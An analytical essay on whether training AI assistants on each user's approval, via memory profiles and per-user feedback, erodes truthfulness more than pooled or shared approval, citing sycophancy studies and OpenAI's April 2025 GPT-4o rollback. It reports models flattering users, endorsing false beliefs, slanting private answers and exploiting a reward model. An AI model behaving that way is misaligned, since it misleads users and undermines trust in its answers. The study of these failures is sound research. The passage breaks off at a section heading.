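# Does optimizing for individual users' approval erode truthfulness more than optimizing for aggregate approval?

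## Approval, truthfulness and the argument to be tested

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from approval. People compare or rate answers, and developers train the system to give more of the kind that people liked. This usually favors truthful answers, because most people who ask a question want the right answer, but it can favor false ones when the right answer is unwelcome. An assistant that depends on the approval of many different people cannot easily tell all of them what they want to hear, but one that answers each person in private and stores information about them perhaps can. Newspapers, advertisers and political campaigns had to choose between one message for everybody and a separate message for each listener long before chatbots existed.

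In an invented example, a town put speed cameras on some of its roads. Over the next two years, crashes fell by 10% on those roads and by 8% on the others. Ana believes the cameras save lives. Ben believes the town put them up to raise money and that they do nothing for safety. Both ask an assistant whether the cameras reduced crashes. The figures support only a tentative answer, which is that the cameras may have reduced crashes a little, but the difference could be due to chance.

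Suppose the answer goes on the town's website, where Ana, Ben and everyone else read the same text and vote on it. "The cameras work" will annoy Ben, and "the cameras do nothing" will annoy Ana. The dull answer delights nobody, but it may well get the most votes. In two private chats, however, Ana can get "crashes on the camera roads fell by 10%" and Ben can get "crashes fell almost as much on roads with no cameras at all". Both go away pleased, and neither sees what the other got.

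Real products adjust their answers to the user. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT's custom instructions and memory to give it statements on issues that divide Republican and Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers varied with the political views it had inferred. This variation alone doesn't show that any answer was false, since good advice can differ between people. The concern is with questions like Ana's and Ben's, where the facts are the same for both.

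### How approval becomes training

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides this standard method into three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences, typically by showing someone two answers to one prompt and asking which is better, and use these choices to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Third, during reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' software adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

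The usual reward model rests on a simple formula. If two answers to the same prompt have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer 1 is

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, and if answer 1 scores two points higher, its chance rises to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's actual choices. The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only through those choices, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, just better than the alternative shown.

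An answer's score also depends on the prompt. If prompts often contain the asker's opinion, and answers that agree with it tend to win, the reward model can learn the general pattern "agree with whoever is asking". A single reward model trained on the choices of thousands of strangers can then give high scores to opposite answers for Ana and Ben. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. A stranger judging the answer to Ana's prompt has less reason than Ana to care whether she turns out to be right.

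Paid annotators with written guidelines have done much of the judging, but companies also use signals from their own customers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and the weights given to these signals shape the model's behavior. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals. The resulting model flattered and validated users so noticeably that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release.

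*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of training on approval, using Meta's chatbot. Users can leave a heart on an answer, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. The team assembled a million examples, over-representing hearts so that a tenth of the answers had one, and trained a model to predict the chance of a heart from the answer and up to ten preceding turns of conversation. They then trained the assistant on three scores, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety and a varying weight on hearts. Compared with no weight on hearts, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts from real users by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. So training on approval does increase approval. Its other effects are less clear, and Han and colleagues caution that the heart model, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone.

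All those hearts were pooled, and no user had their own reward model. "Aggregate approval" can mean pooled ratings like these, but it can also mean a public vote on a single text, as on the town's website.

### What memory adds when the assistant answers

Training shapes the assistant before Ana types anything. Personalization, meaning any change in the output based on what the system knows or infers about the user, can also happen later, when the assistant answers. OpenAI explains on a help page that ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones, much as it does with instructions the user has written. The underlying model can stay the same for everyone while the text it works from differs.

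OpenAI's *Dreaming* traces ChatGPT's memory feature to April 2024, when ChatGPT could save notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that". In April 2025, ChatGPT began to assemble memories in the background from the user's chat history, and in 2026 OpenAI built a larger system on that process. The result is a memory profile, a stored summary of facts about the user. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for the profile.

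Users write little of this themselves. Dash (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. 52% contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were based directly on what the user had told it. So Ben would not have to state his opinion of speed cameras when he asks his question, because an old complaint about a fine might be enough for the system to infer it.

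Memory can make an answer better. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a long checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it names the part that fits this user's camera and housing, an answer that wouldn't suit every photographer.

When a user shares a conversation by link, the link does not include the list of memory sources behind an answer, so a friend who reads Ben's answer cannot see which facts about Ben helped to shape it. OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information from personal accounts for training when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The product thus combines a private profile for each user with training on data pooled from many users. An assistant that also adjusted itself separately to each user's own thumbs-ups would go further toward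 optimizing for individual approval.

### Truthfulness and the ways of falling short of it

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish honesty from truthfulness. A system is honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if what it says is true. They prefer truthfulness as a standard, partly because it can be judged without working out what a machine "believes", and partly because a system rewarded for a falsehood could come to believe it and so pass an honesty test.

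In Ana and Ben's case, it is still not enough for each sentence to be true. Truthfulness has to mean saying what the evidence supports and not creating false beliefs, whether through false statements, omission or slanted selection. Slant is the distance between what a message conveys and what the speaker's own evidence shows. Ana's private answer contains no false sentence, since crashes on the camera roads did fall by 10%. But she will conclude that the cameras caused the whole drop, when the comparison with other roads suggests they account for perhaps two percentage points at most.

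Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, and among people it normally implies that the speaker meant to. Intention is awkward to apply to a language model. Evans and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no selection for truth. Deception can also be defined without intention: a model deceives if training favored a message for its effect on the listener and that effect included a false belief. In 2021, Evans and colleagues warned of a single system "telling personalised lies to millions of people".

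Flattery is praise beyond what its object deserves, given in order to please. A flattering answer can be true. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user with the persona of an engineer solves a simple arithmetic problem and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 responds with "Great work!" and a compliment to engineers. The solution was correct, and the reply said nothing false about it. The reply was still flattery because the problem was trivial for an engineer, though similar praise would have been fitting for a five-year-old. The paper defines excess praise as the praise given minus the praise warranted, or zero if the result is negative. The warranted amount rises with how far the user's contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user.

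Sycophancy, the wider term, means agreement or praise that the facts do not warrant, given because the user will like it. Dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people for personal gain. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and observe that this older sense assumes a human motive. For an assistant, "because the user will like it" is better read as meaning that training rewarded such responses.

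Researchers disagree somewhat about how to recognize sycophancy in practice. The experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) count agreement as sycophantic only when the model repeats a user's false claim despite correctly answering a neutral version of the question. This excludes errors caused by ignorance, but it also misses sycophancy that involves no false claim. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, require no factual error. They look for a cue from the user, a shift in the answer toward that cue, and a resulting loss in the quality of the information, such as a missing caveat or an unexamined assumption. By their test, a warm tone alone is not sycophantic, but Ana's answer is if the system knew her opinion and dropped the comparison roads to suit it. Their test is more useful for the question of approval, because a system under pressure to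 please can usually do so without outright falsehoods.

### The argument in four premises and a conclusion

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contrasts chatbots with courtiers, who often flatter in front of other people who may sneer. The paper calls a chatbot's one-to-one flattery a "private mirror" because no audience is there to correct the picture. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the more personal the sycophancy, the worse its effects. For example, telling a man who wants to put his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency that it is a great idea does some harm, but telling him it is a great idea *given his expertise in finance* probably does more.

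Spelled out, the reasoning from private audiences to lost truthfulness has four premises, and the fifth line is the conclusion:

1. People approve more of agreement than of correction.
2. One message for many people who differ cannot agree with all of them.
3. So a mixed audience limits how much falsehood pays.
4. Memory, personalization and per-user feedback let a system give each person a separate message, which that person alone judges.
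5. So optimizing for individual approval erodes truthfulness more than optimizing for aggregate approval does.

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument needs. Let a share $p$ of the town side with Ana and the rest with Ben, where $p$ is at least one half. Assume that a user always approves of an answer that takes their side and never of one that takes the other side, and that the accurate answer wins approval from a fraction $t$ of users in both camps. On the website, the best that pandering can earn is $p$, so accuracy pays whenever $t > p$. In private chats pandering earns the approval of everybody, so accuracy loses whenever $t < 1$. The two arrangements lead to different behavior only when

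$$p < t < 1.$$

With a 60–40 split and $t = 0.7$, the accurate answer gets 70 votes per hundred people on the website and the pandering answer gets 60. In the chats, the pandering answer wins by 100 to 70. If 90% of the town sides with Ana, the pandering answer wins on the website too.

Premise 1 is a claim about $t$. If people like a correction nearly as much as agreement, $t$ is close to 1 and private answers do little damage. This could easily be true when users experience the consequences of errors. A cook who is given the wrong oven temperature finds out at dinner, and may stop using the assistant even if it was agreeable. Much then depends on whether people give their approval before or after the consequences arrive.

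Vague messages are the obvious problem for premise 2. Ana and Ben can each take "Road safety is complicated and residents on both sides have raised fair points" as agreement. The premise also holds only if people differ on the matter at hand. People of every age, income and party may still share a misconception, and then a single false message agrees with all of them.

Premise 3 does not strictly follow from the two before it. Even if no message can please everyone, the one that wins the most approval can be false if it appeals to a large enough majority, or to a minority that votes far more eagerly than the rest. The speed-camera example favours the argument because the truth happens to lie between the two camps. If both camps err in the same direction, a compromise between them is also wrong. A mixed audience probably keeps a speaker honest only if some of its members know the facts or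 can check them, and if their disapproval counts against the speaker.

Premise 4 combines several capabilities that can occur separately, as the intermediate case of private profiles and pooled ratings shows. Developers can also forbid some kinds of tailoring. OpenAI (2025), in its published rules for model behavior, gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who hand in the same proof and should get the same score. If training made models follow it, such a rule would confine personalization to tone and relevance. An assistant may also not need a memory profile to pander. When Ben asks "aren't these cameras just a cash grab?", his question already contains everything the assistant needs to pander to him, and a profile adds little.

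The conclusion is a comparison, so it can fail even if all four premises hold to some degree. It isn't obvious how to compare the harm of one shared falsehood that reaches the whole town with that of thousands of small private slants. Memory may improve some answers, as it did for the photographer, while it slants others. Approval is also seldom the only thing in the reward. OpenAI scores answers for correctness too, and Han and colleagues trained for helpfulness and safety alongside hearts. With enough weight on correctness, the difference between pleasing one person and pleasing many might shrink to almost nothing.

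## What "individual" and "aggregate" approval mean

"Aggregate approval" can refer to at least three arrangements. One is what chatbot companies do when they train on their customers' ratings. Under this arrangement, an assistant is almost as free to flatter each user as if it sought only that user's approval.

The town's website collects shared-message approval, where many people judge the same text and the site counts an average or a majority. Cross-group approval also applies to a single text, which scores well only if groups that usually disagree both like it. For instance, the score could be the lower of the two groups' approval rates. With pooled private approval, each user rates their own answer and the developer combines all the ratings into one training signal, so Ana's and Ben's ratings are averaged together although neither has seen the other's answer. A true per-user objective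 gives each person a separate reward model or set of weights, or at least a separate profile.

| Arrangement | Whose rating counts | What the speaker can know about the judge | Who else sees the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-message approval | Everyone's, for the same text | The makeup of the crowd | Everyone |
| Cross-group approval | Both camps', for the same text | The makeup of the crowd | Everyone |
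| Pooled private approval | Each user's, for their own answer, then averaged | Whatever the conversation and memory profile contain | Nobody, unless the user shares it |
| Per-user objective | One user's, for their own answers | The same, plus that user's past ratings | Nobody, unless the user shares it |

Developers also pool ratings from people who did not ask the question, which may matter a good deal. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes Schulman's guess that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, especially if that person is the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three relevant preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from different models. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written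 the request. For Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, annotators in five countries compared four answers at a time.

The team measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that a grading model marked as invalid, this margin was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits Schulman's guess, but the collections also differ in their questions and raters, so it's hard to say which difference caused the gap.

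### Why an average over private chats still rewards tailoring

Suppose people in the town ask a simpler question than before: did crashes on the camera roads fall? The true answer is yes. Half the town sides with Ana and half with Ben, and these invented figures give the percentage who would approve of each answer:

| | "Yes, they fell" (true) | "No, they didn't" (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's side | 90 | 20 |
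| Ben's side | 50 | 80 |
| Whole town | 70 | 50 |

If everyone must get the same answer, the true one gets higher average approval, 70 compared with 50. In private chats, an assistant can raise its average approval to 85 by telling each side what it already believes, "yes" for Ana's and "no" for Ben's. Ana's answer is true, but the assistant would have told her "yes" whatever the figures were.

If we add one more possible answer, Ana gets an inaccurate one too. Suppose 95% of Ana's side and 30% of Ben's approve of "Yes, and the cameras caused the whole drop". On the website, this answer gets 62.5% approval and scores lower than the plain "yes". In the chats, it is the answer Ana's side approves of most, and giving it to them raises the average to 87.5%. That average includes everybody's ratings, but the policy that achieves it gives nobody in the town an accurate answer.

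Training can find such a policy because a reward model can learn that "no" does well after a complaint about cash grabs and badly after praise for the cameras. The training software then tries to raise the average score

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a conversation, $y_i$ the assistant's answer in it and $r$ the score. Ben's answer appears in Ben's term of this sum and nowhere else. Changing it to please him costs nothing in Ana's term. The average is therefore highest when the assistant picks the best-scoring answer for each conversation separately:

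$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{y}\, r(x_i, y) \;\ge\; \max_{y}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x_i, y).$$

The right side is the best a speaker can do with one answer for everybody. The two sides are equal only if some single answer scores highest in every conversation. Taking an average doesn't make the assistant compromise between Ana and Ben, because it can give them different answers.

A real training run usually also penalizes the assistant for moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the ideal result looks like with this penalty:

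$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The prompt can be a whole dialogue, so earlier turns may reveal the user's stance. Each prompt has its own solution, and other users' prompts don't appear in it.

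Suppose a starting model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. With $\beta = 1$ the rate rises to about 40%, and with $\beta = 2$ to about 65%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, $\beta = 1$ raises the rate to just under 3%. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that there is little agreement to amplify when the starting model is confident in its knowledge whatever the user's stance. Their formula assumes that training can set the answer to each prompt independently. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so what it learns in one kind of conversation can improve or worsen its answers in others.

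### How much the assistant must know about the user

Tailoring works only if the assistant can tell Ben from Ana. In the table with two answers, let $q$ be the probability, given everything in the conversation, that the user is on Ben's side. The expected approval is $80q + 20(1-q)$ for "no" and $50q + 90(1-q)$ for "yes", so the false answer gets higher expected approval only when $q > 0.7$.

The website has the same threshold. If Ben's side grows to more than 70% of the town, the false answer also wins the public vote. Cross-group approval would still favor the true answer, because its lower approval rate among the two groups is 50%, compared with 20% for the false answer. An assistant that seeks approval and is 80% sure which side a user is on is in the same position as one addressing a crowd in which 80% are on that side. If it has no information about the user, it is in the website's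 position and gets the most approval by telling everyone the truth.

When the question isn't enough to identify Ben, a memory profile can raise $q$ above the threshold. The psychological insights that Dash found in ChatGPT's memories seem well suited to doing this.

Reward models often lack such clues about the people whose ratings they learn from. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a rating but never reaches the reward model. It gives the example of a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If the reward model has no information about students' incomes, training produces a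 chatbot that mentions the grant less to everyone, including the students who need it.

They also prove that training on comparisons ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit because it ignores how much people care. Suppose 80% of the students find essay tips worth 2 points and grant information worth 1, while the other 20% find the tips worth 1 and the grant information worth 10. The grant information has the higher average benefit, 2.8 to 1.8, but the essay tips win 80% of the comparisons. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons by people whose preferences differ. A model that predicts the chance of a click on a thumb or heart does estimate an average, but it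 is an average of clicks, which also indicate little about how much an answer mattered.

So pooling does limit how much an assistant can tailor its answers when the reward model has no information that distinguishes users, and the result isn't always good. The information that would let the chatbot mention the grant to the right students is the same sort that lets an assistant tell Ben what he wants to hear.

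Theorists of preference learning mostly see the ability to tell users apart as an opportunity. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) sets the goal of maximizing users' average utility while staying close to a reference model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that earlier work measured success against the best fixed mix of answers for the whole population, and that a guarantee for the population need not hold for groups within it. An assistant with memory can give different people different mixes. If approval is a fair measure of utility, the move from 70 to 85 in the town is progress, and the problem becomes visible only when someone checks the answers against the crash figures.

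### A separate objective for each user

Researchers have built reward models that go beyond pooling. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a common design, in which the score for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y).$$

Each $\phi_k$ scores one style of answer, such as concise or formal, and is the same for all users. Each user has their own weights $w_{u,k}$, which add up to one. If one component tracked agreement, a user who kept rewarding agreement would shift weight toward it and away from the others. A related design, in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025), gives each user a small set of adjustments to the reward model while all users share part of the structure.

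Pooled ratings already reward tailoring, but they also give Ben some protection that a per-user objective removes. When ratings are pooled, the score for telling him "no" depends on everyone whose conversations look like his. Some of those people know the crash figures and will mark a false answer down, even if Ben would have liked it. Under a per-user objective, only his own ratings count. A very detailed profile has a similar effect when ratings are pooled, because few other conversations closely resemble his.

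Some evidence suggests that narrow feedback does damage. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) fine-tuned a model on individual users' preferences after its developers had optimized it for safety and reasoning. On two of three datasets, the model became much better at predicting what users preferred but substantially worse at reasoning and safety, a loss the paper calls the "personalization tax". On the third, where preferences left little room for personalization, both stayed about the same. Reasoning and safety scores don't measure slant, so this supports the worry about truthfulness only indirectly. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism. A reward model that learns from a few of one person's ratings can overfit to them and exaggerate that person's extreme preferences, which makes it easier for an assistant to find answers that score well without serving the user.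 The paper suggests adding a safety model that all users share.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) acknowledges that personal reward models may reinforce people's views through sycophancy, but describes a partial safeguard. In its experiments, the personal model only re-ranks answers that an ordinary language model has already written, so it can't choose a flattering falsehood that isn't among them. The paper also argues that personal models can include people with unusual preferences, whom reward models based on average preferences leave out.

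### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of an assistant trained on approval involved pooled private approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model for the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, and that the assistant learned to exploit this model too easily.

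OpenAI ran A/B tests before release, trying candidate versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those to other versions. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the winning candidate, known inside the company as HH, drew better reactions and brought more people back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH "felt off" because it was too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

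Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. The restored version was also too sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized for this.

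The approval that misled OpenAI was aggregate in the everyday sense, because the company averaged many users' reactions to one default model. But each user had judged only their own conversations, so the average could not show that the model was praising everybody. Even a single model produces different messages for different users if its habit is to praise whoever is typing.

The episode is weaker evidence about tailoring answers to what a system knows about a person, because the model needed no profile to call someone a genius. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. The lack of evidence may mean little because, as Lambert points out, testing the effect of memory requires inventing users who cover the whole range of normal use, which is nearly impossible. The episode also does not show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down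 ratings mattered, since OpenAI changed several things at once. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated blamed training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked.

The backlash may partly reflect the judgment of a mixed audience, because flattery that had pleased people in private looked absurd once users complained about it in public. But the people who complained were the most vocal users, not a random sample, and some may have enjoyed the praise for a day before they tired of it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, is consistent with users tiring of the praise, since it attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

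For its next major model, OpenAI used a training signal that did not depend on whether users liked the answer. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. The conversations were as private as before, which suggests that a separate check can partly replace an audience in discouraging sycophancy. But some users found the new model cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

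### Personalization as a remedy

OpenAI also proposed more personalization as part of the fix. It argued that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". It promised to let users choose from several default personalities and steer a conversation with real-time feedback.

There is a reasonable case for letting users choose through a setting. If Ben dislikes flattery and most users enjoy it, a default trained on pooled ratings will flatter him anyway unless his chats reveal that he dislikes it. A setting lets him opt out before any particular answer is at stake. Someone can sincerely ask for blunt corrections and still give each one a thumbs-down, so the setting may be a better guide to what he wants than his reactions are.

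But people who love agreement can choose it too. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists OpenAI's rules for model behavior as of February 2025. Both "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" are user-level rules, which a user's explicit instructions can override. Real-time feedback is riskier than a fixed setting because it again relies on momentary reactions, now from one person.

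Profiles can also make a model more sycophantic without anyone asking for it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, but it found no increase from user context in GPT 5.1, so the effect isn't inevitable. Letting users choose between a "candid" and a "friendly" voice seems fairly safe if the facts stay the same. A system that infers Ben's opinions and adjusts the content of its answers to them is much harder to defend as a cure for sycophancy.

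In the same statement, OpenAI said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. This would bring back some shared judgment, because many people would evaluate the same default. But they would be voting on a general manner of answering, such as being supportive, without seeing what the assistant would tell Ben.

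## How far people approve of being agreed with

The idea that human ratings teach assistants to agree with people owes much to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The team, at Claude's developer Anthropic, analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the crowdworker dataset. They had the model GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

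$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}}.$$

Each $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they have the same amount. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much that feature matters to the people choosing. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

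Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points. So raters somewhat favored agreement when truthfulness and everything else were equal. This isn't enough to support Premise 1, because an assistant has a reason to give up truth only where agreement earns more approval than truth does.

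The same team tested this conflict with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains. For each one, they compared a correction with an answer that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 candidates per misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, though the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

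Human judges behaved somewhat similarly. Five crowdworkers compared each agreeing answer with an explained correction, and they tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else's misconception, though some of them may have shared it, and they couldn't look anything up. Some of their votes for false answers probably came from not knowing which answer was true, rather than from liking agreement. Better-informed raters could avoid those mistakes without liking agreement any less.

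### Agreement that the facts warrant

An assistant should agree with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun. The 2023 analysis counted this as matching the user's beliefs, just as it counted agreement with a conspiracy theory, so its result could partly reflect people who were right and liked hearing it. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the two cases.

Their method uses a language model as a grader, which first gives each of the user's claims one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. It then rates the assistant's response on a seven-step scale of agreeableness, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A response counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, and as inappropriate pushback if it challenges a claim that is fine. The grader's verdicts matched the majority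 verdict of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples, and an expert panel's verdicts on 92 of 99 other examples.

The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and graded the 41,783 in which the user made some claim. The "gap" below is the first row minus the third. The last two rows are calculated the same way for inappropriate agreement and inappropriate pushback.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
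|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| **Gap, all claims** | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

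In all three datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. But a tie was the most common result in each, and where the two answers differed, the more agreeable one won only about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. In every dataset, the gap was larger for valid factual claims, where agreement is harmless, than it was overall. The gap in inappropriate agreement was at most about 2 points.

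In the last row, Chatbot Arena users disliked answers that wrongly challenged them more than they liked answers that wrongly agreed with them. Disliking mistaken corrections is reasonable, but it would look like a preference for agreement in any study that didn't check who was right. Training on it may still lead an assistant to agree with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most of the claims in a dataset are valid, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even when a claim is false.

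These figures depend on the grader. When two other language models graded parts of the same data, the overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets, at 7 to 10 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points in Community Alignment. But the graders often differed on which answer in a given pair was more agreeable, so the averages are more trustworthy than the figures for narrow groups of claims.

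With that caution, the user's attitude seems to matter a lot. When Chatbot Arena users made contested claims and sounded defensive or settled in their view, the gap was 18.8 points. When they made invalid claims but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, meaning they chose the less agreeable answer more often. Ben's question, "aren't these cameras just a cash grab?", is the defensive kind. If he had asked what he might be getting wrong, he might have liked a correction.

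The data don't settle whether people want the truth more when a mistake would have serious consequences. The gap was smaller for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in HH-RLHF (2.9 points versus 12.5), but larger in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8).

### Does it matter who asked the question?

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment on invalid moral claims fits Schulman's guess that sycophancy arises when people judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues argue that a rater who shares the asker's misconception will favor an answer that repeats it, and that this happens most reliably when the rater is the asker. They conjecture, but don't test, that training on askers' own ratings therefore produces more sycophantic assistants than training on independent judges' ratings.

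The three datasets don't properly test the conjecture either. A proper test would have the people who asked the questions and a separate group of strangers judge the same answers. The overall figures also fit the conjecture badly, since the largest gap is in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers only played the part of the user.

Several other differences could explain the contrast:

- **The answers.** Chatbot Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also be better written or more detailed. In Community Alignment, most pairs of answers were equally agreeable.
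- **The topics.** Users' beliefs about themselves came up in 37% of the Community Alignment examples, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena and 13% in HH-RLHF. Even among moral claims, the particular disputes surely differed.
- **The users' attitudes.** Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users who signaled that they didn't want to hear disagreement.
- **The task.** A Chatbot Arena voter can pick whatever they personally enjoy. An annotator in a project about values may think harder about which answer is defensible.

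Language is a less likely explanation, because the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was just 0.7 points. The American annotators in that dataset preferred answers that were more agreeable by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims, but less agreeable by 14.2 points on contested claims about the users themselves. Each figure rests on a few hundred comparisons, so neither deserves much weight. Still, they give some reason to doubt that a carefully recruited panel simply prefers the truth.

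Variety among raters would matter mainly when they judge other people's claims. A varied panel only makes it more likely that some raters disagree with Ben about speed cameras and so gain nothing from seeing him flattered. Raters who share his opinion may still reward the flattery as readily as he would.

### When training turns a preference into a habit

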